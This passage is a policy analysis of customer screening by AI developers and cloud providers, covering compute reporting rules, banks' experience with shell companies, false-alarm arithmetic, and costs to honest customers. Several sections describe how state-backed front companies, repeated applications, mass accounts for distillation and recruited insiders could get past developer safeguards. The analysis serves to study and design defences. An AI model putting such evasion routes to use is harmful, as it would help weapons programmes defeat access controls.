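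Egan and Heim proposed that cloud companies check any customer that rents more than a set amount of computing power, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. The government could then tell a cloud company to cut off one customer without banning a whole country. The threshold would be high enough to cover only customers training the most advanced models, and officials would revise it as technology improved. This makes screening much easier, because few customers rent thousands of chips and those that do are easy to notice.

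The Commerce Department proposed a broader rule in January 2024. It would have required US cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and its beneficial owners, using the same 25% ownership threshold as banks. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department based the proposal on an executive order Donald Trump signed in January 2021 and one Joe Biden signed in October 2023.

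The draft is not in force, and the department does not appear to have issued a final version. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training, but he left his own 2021 order in place, so the department could still finish the part about identity. Its November 2026 chip rule also leads data centres to check some of the same things about large customers, because they have to know where a customer's ultimate parent is based to tell whether they need a licence.

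Even a finished cloud rule would miss most use of AI through customer accounts. The draft covered services on which customers can run software they choose. A state that rented servers to run an open-weight model would have had to identify itself, but one that only sent questions to Claude would not. The government would need a separate rule to cover customers of hosted models. Developers of these models have millions of small customers, and no obvious threshold separates a weapons laboratory from a software company.

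### What banks have learned

Shell companies, which have no real business, have long been a problem for banks. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and emailed firms that set up companies for clients, contacting more than 3,700 of them in 182 countries. Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the rules better than those in rich countries such as the United States. A developer that accepts a registration certificate as proof of identity is therefore relying on someone else's check, which may never have happened.

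Weapons buyers have used front companies. In 2014 US prosecutors charged Li Fangwei, a Chinese businessman accused of supplying Iran's missile programme. They said he had used front companies to get around US sanctions, moving about $8.5 million through US banks in more than 165 payments. The banks' checks had not stopped the payments, but the banks' records helped investigators trace the network, and the government seized nearly $6.9 million. Screening that fails at first can still be useful if the records are kept.

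Banks also raise many false alarms. The Bank Policy Institute, a US industry group, surveyed 19 banks in 2018. The banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts in the previous year and filed about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, or one for every 25 alerts. At the typical bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of reports. The institute wanted lighter rules, so it had reason to stress the waste. The 4% may also understate how many reports were used, because investigators can search old reports without contacting the bank. Even so, the banks needed thousands of staff to find a small number of useful cases.

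### Why most flagged accounts would be honest

AI developers would face the same problem. Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 200 belong to front companies for weapons programmes. Its check catches 95% of fronts and wrongly flags 1% of honest customers. All these numbers are assumptions, and no real check is likely to be this good. The check finds 190 fronts but also flags about 10,000 of the 999,800 honest accounts, so fewer than one flagged account in 50 is a front.

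The developer can't close all the flagged accounts, because that would cut off about 53 honest customers for every front it stopped. If each review took an hour, reviewing the flagged accounts would occupy about six people for a year. The developer could instead run a second check on these accounts, using different evidence. If the second check had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, about 180 fronts and 100 honest customers would still be flagged. Independent errors are hard to achieve in practice, though, because an honest company with untidy ownership records may look suspicious in both checks.

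A small vetted group changes the sum. Suppose 200 organisations apply for access and two are fronts.

| | All accounts | Applicants for vetted access |
|---|---|---|
| Number checked | 1,000,000 | 200 |
| Fronts (assumed) | 200 | 2 |
| Fronts flagged, on average | 190 | 1.9 |
| Honest customers flagged, on average | 9,998 | 2 |
| Share of flags that are fronts | 1.9% | 49% |

About half the flags are now correct because fronts make up 1% of the applicants, compared with 0.02% of all accounts. If fronts were as rare among the 200 applicants as among the million accounts, flags would be as unreliable as before, despite the smaller group. But having so few applicants does let the developer investigate all of them, whatever the check shows, or use a stricter check. A check that flagged 20% of honest customers would produce about 40 extra reviews among the 200, compared with nearly 200,000 among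 the million.

Front companies that don't apply for vetted access remain among the ordinary account holders. Vetting works best for help that few honest customers need, such as help with dangerous viruses, and it does little to restrict help that almost everyone wants.

### How many times can a front try?

A state needs only one of its fronts to succeed. If it makes 50 attempts and the developer has an independent 95% chance of catching each one, the chance of catching all 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 92%.

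Real attempts are not independent, which can help the developer. Suppose that after catching one front, the developer recognises nine in ten of the same state's later attempts because they reuse a phone, payment card or address. The rest go through the usual check, which misses 5%, so each later attempt has a 0.5% chance of getting through (0.1 × 0.05). The chance of stopping all 50 attempts becomes 0.95 × 0.995⁴⁹, or about 74%, and the state's chance of success falls from 92% to 26%.

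Sharing evidence between companies helps for the same reason. If the state makes ten attempts at each of five developers and they share nothing, each company has to catch its first front without any clues, and the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 38%. If the developers share what they find, the chance falls back to 26%. A US law protects banks from being sued for sharing information about suspected money laundering, but AI developers' legal protection is less clear.

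The connection between attempts can also help the state. If a real trading company with a real owner fools one developer, it will probably fool the other four. A rejected applicant can learn from the rejection, though OpenAI limits this by refusing to explain individual decisions. Anthropic lets rejected applicants for its cyber programme try again after seven days, so one company could make 50 attempts in just under a year, improving its evidence each time. But 50 applications from the same company should be easy to notice, so a careful state would apply through different companies.

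### What screening does for each route

| Control | Accounts | Distillation | Recruitment | Legal compulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on answers | Block dangerous answers, allow routine help | Keep most dangerous answers out of the copy | No effect on know-how | Still apply to a compelled customer |
| Identity checks | Stop invented people, not real stand-ins | Make thousands of accounts more expensive | Useful when hiring | No effect, because the customer is genuine |
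| Ownership checks | Find open subsidiaries and careless fronts | The same | No effect | Show which governments could put pressure on the owner |
| Vetted access | Keeps the least restricted models from most fronts | Keeps their answers from most copiers | Gives states more people to recruit | Lets a developer refuse customers at risk |
| Monitoring and shared evidence | Link accounts with the same hidden buyer | The best defence against large campaigns | May reveal odd questions from approved staff | May reveal a sudden change in use |

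Screening helps most against access through accounts, the route it was designed for. Vetted access makes it considerably harder for a front to get answers about dangerous biology, but for ordinary engineering help, identity checks mostly stop careless buyers.

Identity checks could hinder large distillation campaigns more than a weapons laboratory. The campaign attributed to Alibaba used about 25,000 accounts. If each account had required a different real person, the operators would have had to recruit about 25,000 people. Paying them an assumed $100 each would cost about $2.5 million, which a large technology company could afford, but recruiting so many people would be slow and hard to hide. A weapons laboratory that needs 5,000 answers on one subject could get them through a single verified account.

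Customer checks do little to stop a state from recruiting insiders, and vetted access may create new targets. If 200 organisations each gave 75 people access, 15,000 people outside the developer could use a less restricted model. A state could bribe or threaten any of them. Anthropic requires background checks for its higher tiers, and OpenAI's biology terms cover controls on insiders, but both companies rely mainly on customers to carry out these measures. The April breach, which involved a contractor, shows that suppliers' staff are also a risk.

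Screening gives a developer some protection against foreign governments that legally compel companies to hand over their access. The developer can refuse a company whose government might do this, or withdraw approval if the government later does. But it has to judge the risk in advance, so it will turn away some companies that would never have received an order. None of these controls restrains the developer's own government, which already helps Anthropic decide who gets Specialized Access.

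The controls would therefore do the most good if developers checked some customers more thoroughly than others. Developers have good reason to investigate a customer's owners and staff closely before removing safeguards on biology or hacking for that customer. For other customers, linking related accounts is likely to achieve more than collecting a passport from each one, because determined states can supply passports but find it harder to run many fronts without reusing details that connect them.

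### What honest customers pay

When a developer collects customers' identity documents, somebody might steal them. Anthropic has the contractor Persona collect and hold customers' documents and selfies, and says its contracts limit what its partners can do with them. TechRadar reported that when Anthropic introduced the checks, some users worried that their data would be used for other purposes, which the company denied. Such contracts don't prevent theft, however. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained identity photos of about 70,000 users through an outside supplier.

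Keeping prompts is also a problem for hospitals and other customers with confidential data. Anthropic is developing a system that would run its automated safety checks on records stored in the customer's own cloud. Customers would keep control of their data while the monitoring continued, but the system was not yet generally available in early October.

Small firms find it harder to prove that they are genuine. A large bank can show Anthropic a security certificate and the relevant pages of its annual report, while a new company may have only its registration. In the OpenAI user forum post *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, an independent developer wrote that OpenAI had rejected the application without offering another try, even though its system had reported success. This is a single unverified complaint, but OpenAI's rules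 do state that nobody can manually override a result.

Researchers in poorer countries can face several of these obstacles at once. OpenAI supports its API in many such countries, including Afghanistan and Bangladesh, but Daybreak is not available everywhere. OpenAI also rejects digital identity cards, and the World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. A university laboratory with five staff may do valuable work on a local disease but have no security officer or formal programme for monitoring insiders.

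Experience in banking suggests that companies will avoid such customers instead of paying to check them. Between 2011 and 2018, the number of active correspondent banks, which connect a country's banks to the rest of the world, fell by about a fifth, partly because of the cost of complying with rules against money laundering. Some small, poor countries lost many of their connections. An AI developer could likewise decide that a virologist in a country that brings it little revenue isn't worth the cost of checking.

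Developers could reduce this unfairness by letting a recognised university or health agency vouch for researchers who lack the usual documents. This would work well where the institution is independent, but a government that controls the institution could have it vouch for scientists from a weapons programme.
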